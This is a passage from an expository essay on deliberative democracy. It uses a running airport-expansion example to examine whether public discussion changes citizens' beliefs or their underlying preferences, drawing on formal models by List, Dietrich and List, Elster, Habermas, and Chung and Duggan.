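This calculation applies even if the councillors vote without talking. With three councillors, discussion would add nothing if all had equally good evidence and initially thought the two answers equally likely, because the group would still choose the answer that most councillors' evidence supports. Discussion helps when some people know more than others. If one councillor is right with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.6, a majority vote without discussion is right with probability 0.792. If the better-informed councillor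 can show the others how good her evidence is, they should follow her, and the group is right with probability 0.9.

Discussion may also make people's errors less independent, and List describes a possible trade-off between this and the gain in each voter's reliability. If a shared report raised each of the three councillors' chance of being right to 0.7 and their errors stayed independent, the majority would be right with probability 0.784. If they all followed the report, they would be right or wrong together, and the probability would be 0.7. That is still above the original 0.648, but if the report raised each councillor's chance only to 0.62, the majority would be less likely to be right than if nobody had read it.

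People who expect to share information may also put less effort into finding it. In the original example, if only two councillors had evidence and a coin settled any tie, the group would be right with probability 0.6, so the third councillor's evidence adds only 0.048. If gathering it takes more effort than that gain is worth to her, she will leave it to the others. In *Information Acquisition in Deliberative Democracies*, Domènech-Gironell, Lorecchio and Tejada find such free-riding in a model of voters who share an aim and can pay for information. They also find that deliberation can encourage some voters to become experts, and that overall it may make decisions more accurate.

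All these figures depend on there being a correct answer. As List explains, Condorcet's theorem applies when some independent fact determines which option is right, as in a criminal trial. Now suppose that two councillors would gain from the expansion and the third would lose, and that each has a 0.6 chance of recognizing which option serves her own aims. The figure of 0.648 no longer describes anything, because no single option is the right one for all three. One can still ask how often the two who share an interest would get their way. Either both judge correctly, or one does and the third councillor votes with her by mistake:

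0.36 + 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.552

With perfect information, two of the three councillors would always get their way. The third gets the outcome that suits her with probability 0.448 when everyone is poorly informed and never when everyone is well informed. Pooling information helped all three when they shared an aim, but now it helps two of them at her expense.

Majority rule can still be a fair way to settle such a conflict. List sets out a separate argument that majority rule satisfies the most voters, which makes it the best rule for total welfare if everyone has an equal stake. This argument is about satisfying preferences, so it does not show that the winning side is correct.

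Some theorists treat rankings of policies as beliefs about what is best for the group. In a model by Juan Perote-Peña and Ashley Piggins that List reviews, an objectively correct ranking exists, and people who have part of it right can persuade others whose rankings are close enough to their own. If such a ranking exists, a conflict of aims may be a mistake that discussion can correct, and Condorcet's reasoning applies again. But applying this approach to the airport requires first explaining what would make one weight on quiet correct and another incorrect.

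### What the view predicts

If discussion changes only beliefs, changes of opinion should follow learning. People who learn nothing relevant should keep their policy preferences, however eloquent the speakers were, and people who learn more should, other things being equal, be more likely to change theirs. Researchers have looked for this link among citizens who deliberate about policy. The view allows the same fact to move people in different directions. News that an expansion will bring thousands of new residents to a small town may lead a shopkeeper to support it and someone who likes the town's size to oppose it.

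A change of opinion may also come long after the learning that caused it. Mackie (2006), in *Does democratic deliberation change minds?*, observes that people in politics talk a great deal but are rarely seen to change their minds. He suggests that a network of other attitudes supports each attitude, so an argument strong enough to change one in isolation may fail against that support. Suppose a resident with a weight of 5 on quiet hears a good argument at a meeting and raises her estimate of the chance that the expansion will bring jobs from 0.3 to 0.45. The expansion's value to her rises from −2 to −0.5, so she still votes against it. Some months later, a minor news item raises her estimate to 0.55, and she changes sides. A survey on the night of the meeting would have found no change in her vote, and researchers who surveyed her later might credit the change entirely to the news item.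 Researchers who ask only about votes could therefore miss much of the effect of discussion.

The view can even extend to preferences that look like values. Sarsfield (2006), in *La economía de las creencias*, set out to examine support for democracy with the Latinobarómetro, a survey of Latin American countries. Respondents say whether they prefer democracy to any other form of government and whether they think it solves problems. If people support democracy as a means, those who think it solves problems should be more likely to prefer it. Such a pattern would not be conclusive, because people who value democracy for its own sake may also overestimate what it achieves. Sarsfield allows that some respondents may prefer it "just because".

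On this view, people whose ends conflict should also continue to disagree after they agree on the facts. Good information should bring together the votes of a group with one aim and similar priors, but if members put different weights on jobs and quiet, it may reduce their disagreement, leave it unchanged or reveal it. Two residents whose weights on quiet are 3 and 8 will both oppose the expansion at a 0.2 chance of jobs, but will disagree at 0.6. The view has difficulty explaining why two people who agreed about the effects from the start, but voted on opposite sides, would vote together after a discussion that taught them nothing new about those effects.

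## The view that discussion can change preferences themselves

On the third view of political talk, discussion can change what people want. Two residents who agree about the effects of the airport expansion but plan to vote on opposite sides may end up voting the same way because one of them now wants something different. The reasons people give each other can change preferences in this way, and many deliberative theorists think they should.

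### The case for changing what people want

In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster objects to adding up preferences without asking where they came from. In Aesop's fable, the fox decides that the grapes are sour because he can't reach them. Someone who went only by the fox's preferences would conclude that he loses nothing by going without the grapes. A family that has lived under a flight path for thirty years may likewise no longer care about quiet because it gave up hoping for any. Elster calls such preferences *adaptive*. He also distrusts preferences that people hold only because their neighbours do or don't share them. In each case something outside the person has shaped the preference, so it lacks what he calls autonomy.

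If a government refused to count such preferences, people who wanted power would soon take over the job of deciding which ones to exclude and use it for their own purposes. Public debate would instead let people revise their preferences themselves. Elster describes a simplified version of this ideal, which he associates with Habermas, in which politics should change preferences through debate. In its purest form, everyone would end up wanting the same thing, so there would be no need for a vote.

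Elster finds two premises behind the ideal. The first is that nobody can argue in a public debate that a policy is right just because it is good for him. This premise guarantees only lip service to the common good. The second is that people can't praise the common good indefinitely without coming to care about it, much as Pascal thought that people who act as believers will end up believing. The resident who proposed compensation for forty houses did so because she wanted it for the twelve on her own street. If only the first premise is true, she supports the wider scheme for selfish reasons. If both are true, she comes to care about the other twenty-eight households and would still support the scheme if her own street dropped out of it.

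She might change what she wants only to relieve the discomfort of saying one thing and wanting another. Elster warns defenders of the ideal against this explanation, because a preference adopted for comfort is no more autonomous than the fox's. Defenders have to claim instead that people who argue with reasons open themselves to being persuaded by those reasons, which is a more hopeful view of human psychology.

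### Elster's own objections

Elster sympathizes with the ideal but raises seven objections to it. Several are that discussion might change preferences for the worse. People may become more selfish or less rational in a group, and he notes that the American towns whose public life Hannah Arendt admired sometimes started witch hunts. Errors that people make separately may partly cancel out, but not if people reinforce each other's bias and all err in the same direction. People may also agree out of conformity. Elster means that their real preferences may change when they see which way the majority is going, so a secret ballot wouldn't solve this problem. He would have more confidence in a decision that a minority voted against than in a unanimous one.

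People can also keep their self-interest and adjust their beliefs to fit it. There are usually many ways to serve the common good, and each brings some group an extra benefit. Members of that group will be drawn to an economic theory on which only their favourite arrangement would succeed. Elster's example is the economic theory behind the early Reagan administration, whose supporters he does not accuse of insincerity. In a debate over the airport, a hotel owner might sincerely come to believe that only a longer runway can save the town. Listeners might conclude that the debate had made him more public-spirited, when he had only adopted a belief that suited his interests.

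Even if preferences move towards the common good, they may not converge, because people may hold different ultimate values and usually have to decide before they have resolved their differences. Elster concludes that changing preferences can supplement voting but never replace it. He adds that a little discussion can do more harm than none if it makes some people public-spirited and leaves others as they were. For example, if one district offered to take more flights for the sake of the town, the other districts might let it take them all. Those who turn up to discuss politics are also disproportionately privileged, so a duty to deliberate could give power to a small group who enjoy having it.

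### Acting to succeed and acting to reach understanding

Habermas tried to explain how talk could affect people's ends without manipulating them. In *The Theory of Communicative Action*, published in German in 1981, he distinguishes acting to succeed from acting to reach understanding. Someone who acts to succeed treats other people as part of the situation and uses rewards, threats or well-chosen words to try to get the response she wants. Someone who acts to reach understanding makes claims that others are free to reject, and pursues her own plans only on terms they have accepted.

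Suppose the airport's director tells the resident that her street ought to accept night flights. If he is acting to succeed, he may cite the job forecast, then appeal to her sympathy for the unemployed, then offer free soundproofing, until she agrees. If he is acting to reach understanding, he is claiming that his forecast is true, that it is right to ask this of her street, and that he means what he says. She can challenge any of these claims. If she objects that the plan singles out her street for no good reason, he has to answer her or change the plan.

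The claim to rightness brings ends into the discussion. Habermas thinks people can give reasons for and against a norm, much as they can for a forecast. If so, the director's aims are as open to revision as the resident's. But listeners may find these two kinds of speaker as hard to tell apart as argument and bargaining.

Landwehr and Holzinger (2009), in *Institutional Determinants of Deliberative Interaction*, look at the setting and do not require speakers to be truthful. They hold that basic preferences can't change constantly, because constantly changing goals couldn't guide action. When such preferences do change, it is most likely because the person has reweighed her competing goals and values.

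Landwehr and Holzinger expect discussion to change preferences most often where people can question each other in public and must also reach a joint decision. A panel of experts may have a public exchange without having to agree, while negotiators behind closed doors must agree but don't have to justify what they want. In a typical parliamentary debate, members give a series of speeches defending or attacking a decision the majority has already made. Landwehr and Holzinger therefore expect this kind of debate to change the speakers' preferences least, though it may still affect listeners.

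### When a known property starts to count

None of this explains what happens in the mind of a person whose ends change. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, offer a formal answer. A person's preferences depend on which properties of the options count as reasons for her, and on a *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of those properties. She prefers option *x* to option *y* if

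the properties of *x* that count for her, taken together, rank above the properties of *y* that count for her, taken together.

In *Where do preferences come from?*, the same two authors call the properties that preferences depend on "motivationally salient". A preference may change when a new property becomes salient or an old one stops being salient.

Suppose the resident is certain that the expansion would bring jobs and noise. She also knows that the next town now takes most of the region's flights and that the expansion would spread them more evenly. She has known this for years, but it has never been a reason for her to vote either way.

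| Property | Expansion | Present airport | Counts before the meeting | Counts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brings jobs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps her street quiet | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shares the noise fairly between towns | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Her weighing relation ranks quiet above jobs, but jobs and fairness together above quiet. Before the meeting, she weighs only jobs against quiet, so she opposes the expansion. At the meeting, someone from the next town asks why his children should hear every plane so that hers can sleep. She already knew the facts, but fairness now counts for her. She weighs jobs and fairness together against quiet, and supports the expansion.

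The weighing relation didn't change. It ranked jobs and fairness together above quiet even when fairness played no part in her thinking. A neighbour who ranks quiet above jobs and fairness combined could hear the same speech, start to care about fairness, and still vote against. The model also limits how a speaker can change preferences. A person must be indifferent between two options with exactly the same salient properties, and making a property salient can't change the ranking of two options that both lack it. For example, the man from the next town couldn't use fairness to change her choice between two runway designs that are equally unfair to his town.

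The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that much of Dietrich and List's model is familiar. Multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool in decision analysis, already represents each option as a list of properties and derives preferences from a ranking of such lists. The part of their model that matters most for discussion is that the list of relevant properties can change.

By the definition used here, the resident's basic preference has changed, because she knew all the relevant facts both times but ranked the outcomes differently. A follower of Stigler and Becker could reply that the weighing relation is her real taste and that the meeting only drew her attention to something. This reply preserves the claim that tastes are stable by placing them at a deeper level, as the appeal to hidden skill did for music. But because that deeper taste doesn't depend on what she currently cares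 about, it can't predict her vote unless we also know which properties are salient to her.

The reply raises a fair doubt about how long such changes last. Fairness may matter to the resident while the man from the next town is looking at her and stop mattering once she is at home listening to the planes. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) allow for this by letting the salient properties vary with the setting and include properties of the setting itself. For example, voting for quiet has the property of looking selfish in front of the man from the next town, but not in a private booth. Someone who votes differently in the hall may therefore not have changed her attitude to fairness.

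People can also agree that a property is relevant without ranking the options the same way. Pettit (2024), in *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy*, imagines people on a beach who want to form a human chain to reach a swimmer in trouble. They may disagree about who is tallest, or about whether height matters more than strength in the person at the front, and still agree that height is relevant. Pettit argues that even when people fail to agree on a decision, they gradually accumulate considerations that everyone accepts as relevant, and that this is a major achievement of deliberation. But people can accept that a consideration is relevant without being moved by it. The resident could grant that fairness between towns is relevant and still give it no weight when she votes.

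### Discovering what one already accepts

Catherine Hafer and Dimitri Landa, in *Deliberation as Self-Discovery and Institutions for Political Speech*, treat persuasion as something like learning about oneself. On their account, people don't know in advance all the arguments they would find convincing. Someone who hears a new argument may recognize it as one she accepts, and it then affects what she wants.

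On this account, the resident in the airport example was already disposed to accept the argument about fairness, and she discovered this when she heard it from the man from the next town. Another resident without that disposition would have been unmoved however well he spoke. In Dietrich and List's model, a property can start to count for a person for many different reasons, such as a good argument or a vivid photograph. Hafer and Landa's account is more specific, because the change depends on a match between the argument and the listener.

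Whether such a discovery changes her basic preference depends on which facts count as relevant. If they include facts about which arguments she would accept, she had the same basic preference all along and has only now learned what it was. This would resemble a change of belief, except that the belief is about herself. If only facts about the airport are relevant, her basic preference has changed.

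Whether a speaker helped the resident discover a concern she already had or created a new one matters for judging manipulation. If she already had it, the speaker can claim to have helped her act on her own reasons, and she would have reached the same view by hearing the argument from anyone else. A speaker who created the concern can't make that defence. But even a speaker who only helps people discover their reasons can choose which ones they discover. If the resident would accept one good argument for the expansion and two against it, but only the director speaks, she will hear only the argument in favour, and her vote will reflect only part of what she would accept. An audience therefore has a reason to want speakers on both sides.

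### Arguments as moves in a contest

If the result of a discussion depends on which arguments people hear, it may also depend on the order in which they hear them. Chung and Duggan examine this in *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation* (2019), using a model in which every argument is a standard for ranking positions. In their example, a couple choosing a car has three standards to argue from.

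| | Fuel economy | Cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Sedan | Minivan | Sports car |
| Middle | Minivan | Sports car | Sedan |
| Worst | Sports car | Sedan | Minivan |

In a *myopic discussion*, a car replaces the current choice whenever it does better by the standard someone raises. Suppose the couple starts with the sports car. They switch to the minivan because it uses less fuel, then to the sedan because it uses less still. They return to the sports car because it is cheaper than the sedan, then switch to the minivan because it is cheaper still. Finally, they switch to the sedan because it performs better than the minivan, and the sixth step takes them back to the sports car because it performs better still. If every argument keeps coming up, such a discussion can settle on a position only if no other position beats it by any standard, and none of the three cars meets that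 condition.

*Constructive discussion* adds the rule that once someone has used a standard to justify a car, people may use it again only for a car that ranks even higher by that standard. This rules out endless cycles, because each standard can move the choice only upwards in its own ranking and must eventually run out. The discussion always ends with a car that is best by some standard, but the order of the arguments decides which, because the last standard to run out determines the choice. If the couple starts with the sedan and raises cost, then performance, then fuel economy, they move to the minivan, then the sports car, then back to the sedan, where they stop. If they instead raise performance, then fuel economy, then cost, they end with the minivan. If they raise cost, then fuel economy, then performance, they end with the sports car.

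In what Chung and Duggan call a *debate*, the rule is the same, but two people with opposite preferences take turns choosing the position and the argument. The wife likes the sports car best, then the sedan, then the minivan, and the husband ranks them in reverse. Since the last unused standard decides the matter, each wants to use up the standards that favour the other's preferred car. The wife therefore begins by praising the minivan, her least favourite, for its low cost, which uses up cost as an argument. The husband responds by praising the sports car, his least favourite, for its performance. Only fuel economy is left, and it leads to the sedan.

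Neither spouse can do better by arguing openly for a favourite. If the wife began by recommending the sports car for its performance, the husband would answer with the sedan's fuel economy. Cost would then be the only standard left, and he would get the minivan. The couple ends up with the sedan whichever car they start from, because the starting point does not affect which standards they can use up. The process resembles how two sides sometimes choose an arbitrator, by taking turns to strike names from a list until one is left.

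Chung and Duggan prove that this holds generally when there are finitely many positions and every standard ranks all of them. With an odd number of standards, the debate ends at the position that meets two conditions. Some standard ranks it first, and for each speaker, fewer than half of the standards rank first a position that speaker likes better. With an even number, the first speaker may have a slight advantage. They regard this outcome as more legitimate than those of the other two procedures because it is unique, is supported by a good argument and requires similar concessions from both sides.

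The claim to fairness depends on how people count arguments. Suppose the wife divides performance into acceleration, handling and top speed, and the sports car is best at all three. Three of the five standards now favour her first choice, and by Chung and Duggan's definition the sports car becomes the compromise. Before the debate, the couple would need to agree on what counts as a separate argument, and the model doesn't explain how they could.

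Nobody's preferences change in this debate. At the end the wife still likes the sports car best and the husband the minivan, and each has chosen every argument for its effect on the result. Chung and Duggan allow that both speakers may sincerely want what is best for everyone, but their rankings stay fixed and opposed in that case too. The debate also differs from bargaining by threats, because the outcome would still be the sedan if one of them had a better fallback. The result depends instead on their shared commitment to rules about arguments. The model therefore shows that reasons can determine what a group decides without changing what its members want. It has no jury, so it doesn't cover debates in which two sides compete to persuade a third person.

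### Why opinions can't change one at a time

Other formal work studies what general pattern changes in opinion could follow. List (2007), in *Group deliberation and the transformation of judgments*, represents opinions as the acceptance or rejection of propositions. A proposition may concern a fact or a ranking, such as "the sedan is preferable to the minivan", so the results apply to preferences as well as beliefs. He looks for a rule that determines everyone's opinions after a discussion from everyone's opinions before it.

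List starts with five conditions that look modest, for a rule that turns people's initial opinions into their final ones. The rule should work for any consistent and complete initial opinions, and the final opinions should also be consistent and complete. A group that agrees about everything at the start should still agree at the end. Each person's initial opinions should affect her final ones in at least one case. Her final opinion on any proposition should depend only on what people initially thought about that proposition. For some sets of propositions, List also requires this dependence to be the same for every proposition.

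If the propositions have non-trivial logical connections, only one rule meets all the conditions, and under that rule nobody ever changes their mind. The proof considers how one person's final opinions depend on everybody's starting opinions. An earlier theorem, related to Kenneth Arrow's result on voting, shows that to meet the conditions other than the fourth, she must always adopt the starting opinions of one particular person. The fourth condition requires her own starting opinions to matter, so that person must be herself. The same reasoning applies to everyone else.

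List uses a panel of three climate experts to show why the conditions conflict.

| | Emissions are above a threshold | If they are, the world will warm by at least 1.2°C by 2030 | The world will warm by at least 1.2°C by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | True | True | True |
| Second expert | True | False | False |
| Third expert | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

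Each expert's beliefs are consistent. But if they all adopted the majority view on each proposition separately, they would all accept that emissions are above the threshold and that emissions above it lead to warming, yet deny that the warming will happen.

List thinks the best solution is to drop the condition that people revise each opinion separately. The experts could defer to the majority on the first two propositions and work out the third from those. They would all conclude that the warming will happen, but an expert could manipulate this procedure by lying. The second expert, who doesn't believe in the warming, could pretend to think that emissions are below the threshold. A majority would then appear to reject the first proposition, and the panel would no longer have to conclude that the warming will happen. List describes the choice as a dilemma between a process that changes nobody's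 mind and one that people can manipulate. He also considers a process in which people agree on a left-to-right ordering of the options and then adopt the nearest ranking that fits it, which makes their preferences single-peaked.

The theorem therefore constrains theories of preference change but doesn't prove that preferences can't change. Dietrich and List's model doesn't obviously conflict with it. When fairness starts to matter to the resident, she may revise her ranking of every pair of options that differ in fairness, including plans for motorways and waste sites. List's framework is also narrower than real discussion because it assumes that starting opinions determine final opinions, so two groups that begin with the same opinions must end with the same opinions, whatever anybody says. In Chung and Duggan's constructive discussions, the same starting point leads to different conclusions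 when people raise the arguments in a different order.

### When persuasion leads to the correct choice

Even if discussion doesn't bring everyone to agree, it might improve people's rankings enough for a vote to pick the best option. In *A model of deliberative and aggregative democracy*, Perote-Peña and Piggins (2013) work out when this would be guaranteed. In their model, people who are right about which of two options is better persuade others whose rankings are close enough to their own.

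Suppose the correct ranking of three plans is *X*, then *Z*, then *Y*, and each of the six possible rankings has at least one supporter. If people can talk only to those who share their ranking, nobody learns anything, and no voting rule can guarantee that *X* will win. If people can talk to others whose rankings are fairly different from their own, everyone ends up with the correct ranking, and almost any voting rule will select *X*.

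In the intermediate case, people can learn only from those who disagree with them about a single pair of neighbouring plans. Perote-Peña and Piggins show that one procedure always succeeds here, in which people with the same favourite meet first, and then people with the same last choice.

| Starting rankings | After meeting people with the same favourite | After meeting people with the same last choice |
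|---|---|---|
| *X Y Z* and *X Z Y* | *X Z Y* | *X Z Y* |
| *Z X Y* and *Z Y X* | *Z X Y* | *X Z Y* |
| *Y X Z* and *Y Z X* | *Y X Z* | *Y X Z* |

Some people still think that *Y* is best, but nobody now puts *X* last. If everyone votes against their last choice and the plan with the fewest votes against it wins, *X* is certain to win. An ordinary vote for a favourite could fail to choose *X*. If 60 people out of 100 started with *Y* as their favourite, *Y* would beat *X* by 60 votes to 40. When the same people vote against their last choices, *X* gets no votes against it, *Y* gets 40 and *Z* gets 60.

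The order of the meetings matters too. If people with the same last choice met first, some would end with *X Z Y* and the others with *Z Y X*. Nobody would then put *Z* last, so if each person voted against their last choice, *Z*, the second-best plan, would win. Other ways of scoring first and second choices can't guarantee *X* either. The organizer doesn't need to know which plan is best, but has to decide who talks to whom and when. Perote-Peña and Piggins expect this to make some deliberative theorists uncomfortable.

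The guarantee also depends on the correct view prevailing in every group. Suppose that among the 60 people who favour *Y*, those who wrongly prefer *Z* to *X* are the better speakers and persuade the rest. All 60 then rank *X* last, and *Z* wins even if the correct view prevails in every other group.

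## How to tell a changed belief from a changed preference

Suppose a public meeting turns two neighbours, Clara and Ruth, from opponents of the airport expansion (−1) into supporters (+1). Both began with the same probability that the jobs would come (*p* = 0.4) and the same weight on quiet (*w* = 5). Clara now thinks the jobs are more likely (*p* = 0.6), while Ruth puts less weight on quiet (*w* = 3). Someone who thinks discussion changes only beliefs will say Ruth must have learned something too, while someone who thinks it can change preferences will cite her as an example.

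### Why choices fit both accounts

Watching Ruth make many more choices might not help. A defender of fixed preferences can say that she didn't know how much the noise would bother her. Before the meeting, she thought it equally likely that losing her quiet would cost her 3 or 7. With the expected benefit of the jobs at 4, the plan was worth

½ × (4 − 3) + ½ × (4 − 7) = −1

to her. At the meeting, people who live near other airports convinced her that she would get used to the planes, and that the cost would be 3. The plan is now worth +1. On this account, she ranks fully described outcomes, such as "jobs, noise, and I get used to it", exactly as she did before.

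The same move can explain any switch if the list of uncertain facts is long enough. The list may include what Ruth would enjoy, what she would regret and what she would approve of after reflection. If she starts to care about fairness to the next town, someone defending the move can say she has learned that she would think better of herself for sharing the noise.

This is sometimes the natural description, since a person who has never lived under a flight path may have little idea how she would react to one. If Ruth was unsure, she had a reason to want a trial week of flights before she voted. Suppose her vote decides the matter. If the trial showed that her weight on noise was 3, she would vote for the plan and gain 1. If it showed that her weight was 7, she would vote against and lose nothing. The trial was therefore worth ½ to her. If she had already known that her weight was 5, it would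 have been worth nothing. Her willingness to accept some inconvenience for a trial would therefore be evidence about which account is true, but researchers would have to offer her one before the meeting.

### Dietrich and List's reply

In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, Dietrich and List argue that some switches are better explained without new information. The model differs from their reason-based one in placing each option on several dimensions and adding up the values of the salient ones. A person's utility for an option *x* is then

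*u*(*x*) = sum over the salient dimensions *j* of: *v*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ)

where *v*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) is the value she gives to the option's position on dimension *j*.

Dietrich and List give the example of the sport utility vehicle. Suppose an SUV scores 8 for convenience and 2 for energy efficiency, and a small car scores 5 and 7. A buyer who considers only convenience prefers the SUV by 8 to 5. Once she also considers energy efficiency, she prefers the small car by 12 to 10. Dietrich and List argue that learning alone can't explain why SUVs went out of fashion, because buyers had always known how much fuel SUVs used. But a buyer may know how much fuel a car uses and still have a lot to learn about the effects of its emissions. Petrol prices had also risen, and Dietrich and List only presume that a change would remain after accounting for the rise.

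They also give the examples of a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, and a man who gives up his racism after becoming friends with a neighbour of another race. The neighbour may have disproved some of the man's beliefs about other races, so his case could be a change in belief or in preference. The businessman's change is harder to explain by learning, since he presumably already knew that he would die and that other people were poor.

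Their general reply is that a defender of fixed preferences has to assume that people have beliefs about an enormous number of possibilities. If ten considerations might or might not matter to Ruth, there are 1,024 combinations of them, and she would need a probability for each before the meeting. In the additive model, she needs only ten sets of values, but this reduction depends on the additive form. The weighing relation in their later model may also have to rank all 1,024 combinations.

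People can also stop caring about something. Dietrich and List imagine a poor person who becomes rich and no longer cares about the features of a policy that affect the poor, although he remembers all the facts about poverty. In *Where do preferences come from?*, they add that Bayesian learning tends to rule out possibilities for good, so it is hard to use it to explain why someone would switch back and forth. But mixed evidence can raise a probability one week and lower it the next, so reversals alone are weak evidence of a changed preference. The evidence is stronger if a resident supports the expansion at every meeting and opposes it every night at home, with no news in between.

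Another of their examples is a man fighting alcoholism who stays out of a bar because he expects he would want a drink once inside. A person with fixed preferences who reasons by Bayes's rule has no such motive to avoid free information when she decides alone, because she can't expect it to make her decision worse. If Ruth had stayed away from the meeting for fear that someone would talk her out of caring about quiet, she would have been guarding against a change in her aims. But she might also have stayed away because she distrusted the speakers or her own ability to resist a misleading argument.

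These arguments show that explaining every switch by learning has a drawback, but they don't rule it out. Explaining a switch by a changed preference can be just as easy, because whenever someone changes her vote, an observer can say that a new consideration became salient. Dietrich and List accept that their model needs further assumptions before it can make testable predictions. One could assume, for instance, that at most three yes-or-no properties are ever salient at once. A person could then sort options into at most 2³ = 8 levels of preference, so someone who ranked nine plans without a tie would prove the assumption wrong.

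They also concede that one could equally say Ruth's preferences are stable and the meeting changed how she perceives the options. They think psychologists may have to decide between these accounts. Hudik (2015), in *A comment on Dietrich and List*, argues that the two descriptions aren't always interchangeable, and that explaining a choice requires knowing how the person saw it.

The dispute is easier to settle if researchers decide before the meeting which facts count as relevant. They might list the jobs, the number of flights, the noise level and the effect on the next town, and leave out facts about Ruth's own future approval. They can then ask whether her beliefs about the listed facts explain her switch. A different list might give a different answer, but both sides would know what they disagreed about.

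### Supposing the same facts

Once the facts are listed, a simple test is to ask Clara and Ruth how they would vote if *p* were still 0.4. Clara still has a weight of 5, so she goes back to −1 and opposes the expansion. Ruth stays at +1 and supports it.

The test works better with several values of *p*.

| Supposed chance of jobs | Clara (*w* = 5) | Ruth (*w* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −3 | −1 |
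| 0.4 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.6 | +1 | +3 |
| Point at which she changes sides | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Both women oppose the plan at 0.2 and support it at 0.6, so neither question alone would distinguish them. Each woman changes sides at *w*/10, which reveals *w*, her weight on quiet. Before the meeting, both changed sides at 0.5. Clara still does, but Ruth now changes sides at 0.3.

Many people will have changed in both ways. A third neighbour, Tom, also began at −1 and now has a *p* of 0.5 and a *w* of 4, which gives him +1. The *p* at which he changes sides is now 0.4. Either the new belief or the new weight alone would have brought him to zero, so each accounts for half of his move. If he had come to value the jobs themselves more, part of the effect would have belonged to both changes, because the value of the jobs is multiplied by *p*.

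The researcher also has to hold Clara's other factual beliefs fixed. Suppose she had kept her *p* at 0.4 but learned from the engineer that modern aircraft are quieter. She would still support the plan when asked to suppose a *p* of 0.4, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that her preferences had changed. To avoid this, the researcher should also ask her to suppose that the planes are as loud as she once thought.

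People may also find it hard to reason from a figure they don't believe. If Clara is asked to suppose that *p* is 0.4 but is still influenced by her own estimate of 0.6, she may answer as if *p* were 0.5 and say she is undecided.

### Designs that approximate the test

The most direct alternative is to *measure beliefs and policy preferences separately*, by asking each resident before and after the discussion how likely the expansion is to bring jobs and how she would vote. Landwehr quotes the economist Viktor Vanberg's distinction between what a person values and her theories about what will happen, and this design tries to measure the theories separately. It misses any belief the survey doesn't ask about. Researchers may also mistake an effect for a cause, because someone who has decided to support the expansion may raise her estimate to justify it. Under rational choice theory, preferences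 should not influence beliefs in this way, but they may do so anyway.

A quiz on the facts is a poor substitute for asking about *p*. List points out that beliefs can change without new information in the strict Bayesian sense. In *Jeffrey conditioning*, a person shifts her probabilities without ruling anything out. Suppose Clara thinks the chance of jobs is 0.8 if the official forecast is sound and zero if it isn't. If she gives the forecast an even chance of being sound, *p* is 0.4. The forecaster then answers questions so well that Clara raises the chance that the forecast is sound to 0.75, and *p* becomes 0.6. She might score no better on a quiz, and researchers who relied on it would conclude that her preferences had changed.

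Another design adds an *information-only group*. Researchers randomly assign some residents to read a briefing and others to read it and then discuss it. Suppose support starts at 40 per cent in both groups, then rises to 50 per cent among those who only read and 58 per cent among those who also discussed it. The extra 8 points may not all come from changed preferences, because people also learn from each other in discussion and may read more carefully if they expect to talk. The first 10 points may not all come from changed beliefs either, because a briefing that mentions the next town could make readers care about fairness. Giving the information-only group a recording of the discussion would make the information more equal. The remaining difference would then reflect the effect of taking part, which includes pressure to conform.

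Researchers should also check what the control group received. In a Deliberative Poll, as List describes it, a random sample of the public answers questions, reads balanced material, spends a weekend in discussion and answers the same questions again. Some of these polls have a control group that doesn't deliberate. If that group doesn't get the reading material either, the comparison measures the combined effect of reading and discussion.

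Researchers can instead offer *choices whose consequences are fully known*. When a participant divides a sum of money between herself and a stranger, as in experiments on distribution, she already knows who will get what, so a new belief about that can't explain why she gives more after a discussion. But she may give more because she has learned that most people give half, that the stranger is poor, or that others will hear what she did. The design also removes much of what makes political questions difficult, so people who become more generous with a small sum might not accept more flights over their houses.

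*Follow-up after the discussion* can show whether a change lasts, but not what kind of change it was, because Clara may forget the forecast and Ruth may start to resent the planes again. A late change is just as ambiguous, since either woman may have heard something new after the meeting. Follow-up is more useful when researchers repeat the supposition test. If Ruth changed sides at 0.3 on the night of the meeting and at 0.5 three months later, her new weight on quiet didn't last. Researchers could also ask both women about the proposed motorway. Ruth should now object to it less, while Clara's view should stay the same, unless she also came to trust official forecasts in general at the meeting.

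### Hard cases

The test can draw *attention to a neglected consideration* and so change the preference it is meant to measure. A careful researcher would ask Ruth, before the meeting, to suppose that the next town takes most of the flights, which she knows but never thinks about. That reminder might make her care about fairness before the meeting, so the researcher would find no change after it. To check for this, the researcher could give the reminder to only half of the residents. If those who get it shift as much as people who attend the meeting, attention may explain the whole effect.

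Whether such a reminder reveals or changes a basic preference depends on what counts as taking a fact as known. If it is enough for Ruth to have the fact stored in memory, her basic preference changed when she began to give it weight. If she must have the fact in mind, she may have had the same preference throughout. The informational account works least well for possibilities she had never considered because, as *Where do preferences come from?* explains, a Bayesian must already have given some probability to everything she might later learn.

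*Empathy* usually combines both kinds of change. Suppose a man from the next town describes his broken sleep, and Ruth then gives his suffering twice as much weight in her decision. She may have learned that he suffers twice as much as she thought, or she may care about him twice as much. Her vote depends on how much she thinks he suffers multiplied by how much she cares, so her vote alone can't show which one changed. Researchers could ask her to estimate how many hours of sleep he loses, or tell her the exact number before he speaks. But she may also have learned what losing that sleep is like, which is harder to measure with a questionnaire.

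*Framing* changes people's responses by putting the same fact in different words. "Quiet on eight nights in ten" and "noisy on two nights in ten" describe the same plan. If Ruth supports it under the first description and opposes it under the second, the forecast can't explain the difference. She may still have inferred something from the speaker's choice of words, such as whether he thinks the noise is serious. Dietrich and List would attribute the switch to the features that each description makes salient. But if her vote reverses every time someone rewords the question, she may have no settled preference. Researchers can test this by showing her both descriptions together and asking her to choose again.

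People may also give *answers to please others*. If her neighbours are listening, Ruth might tell a researcher that fairness matters to her, and she might also raise her estimate of the jobs. To test for this, researchers can randomly assign half of the participants to answer in private. Suppose the average point at which residents change sides is 0.5 before the meeting, and afterwards is 0.3 in public and 0.4 in private. Half of the apparent change then depends on the audience. Some of the other half may also be politeness, because people who answer in private still know that a researcher will read their answers.

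## What changes when citizens deliberate about policy

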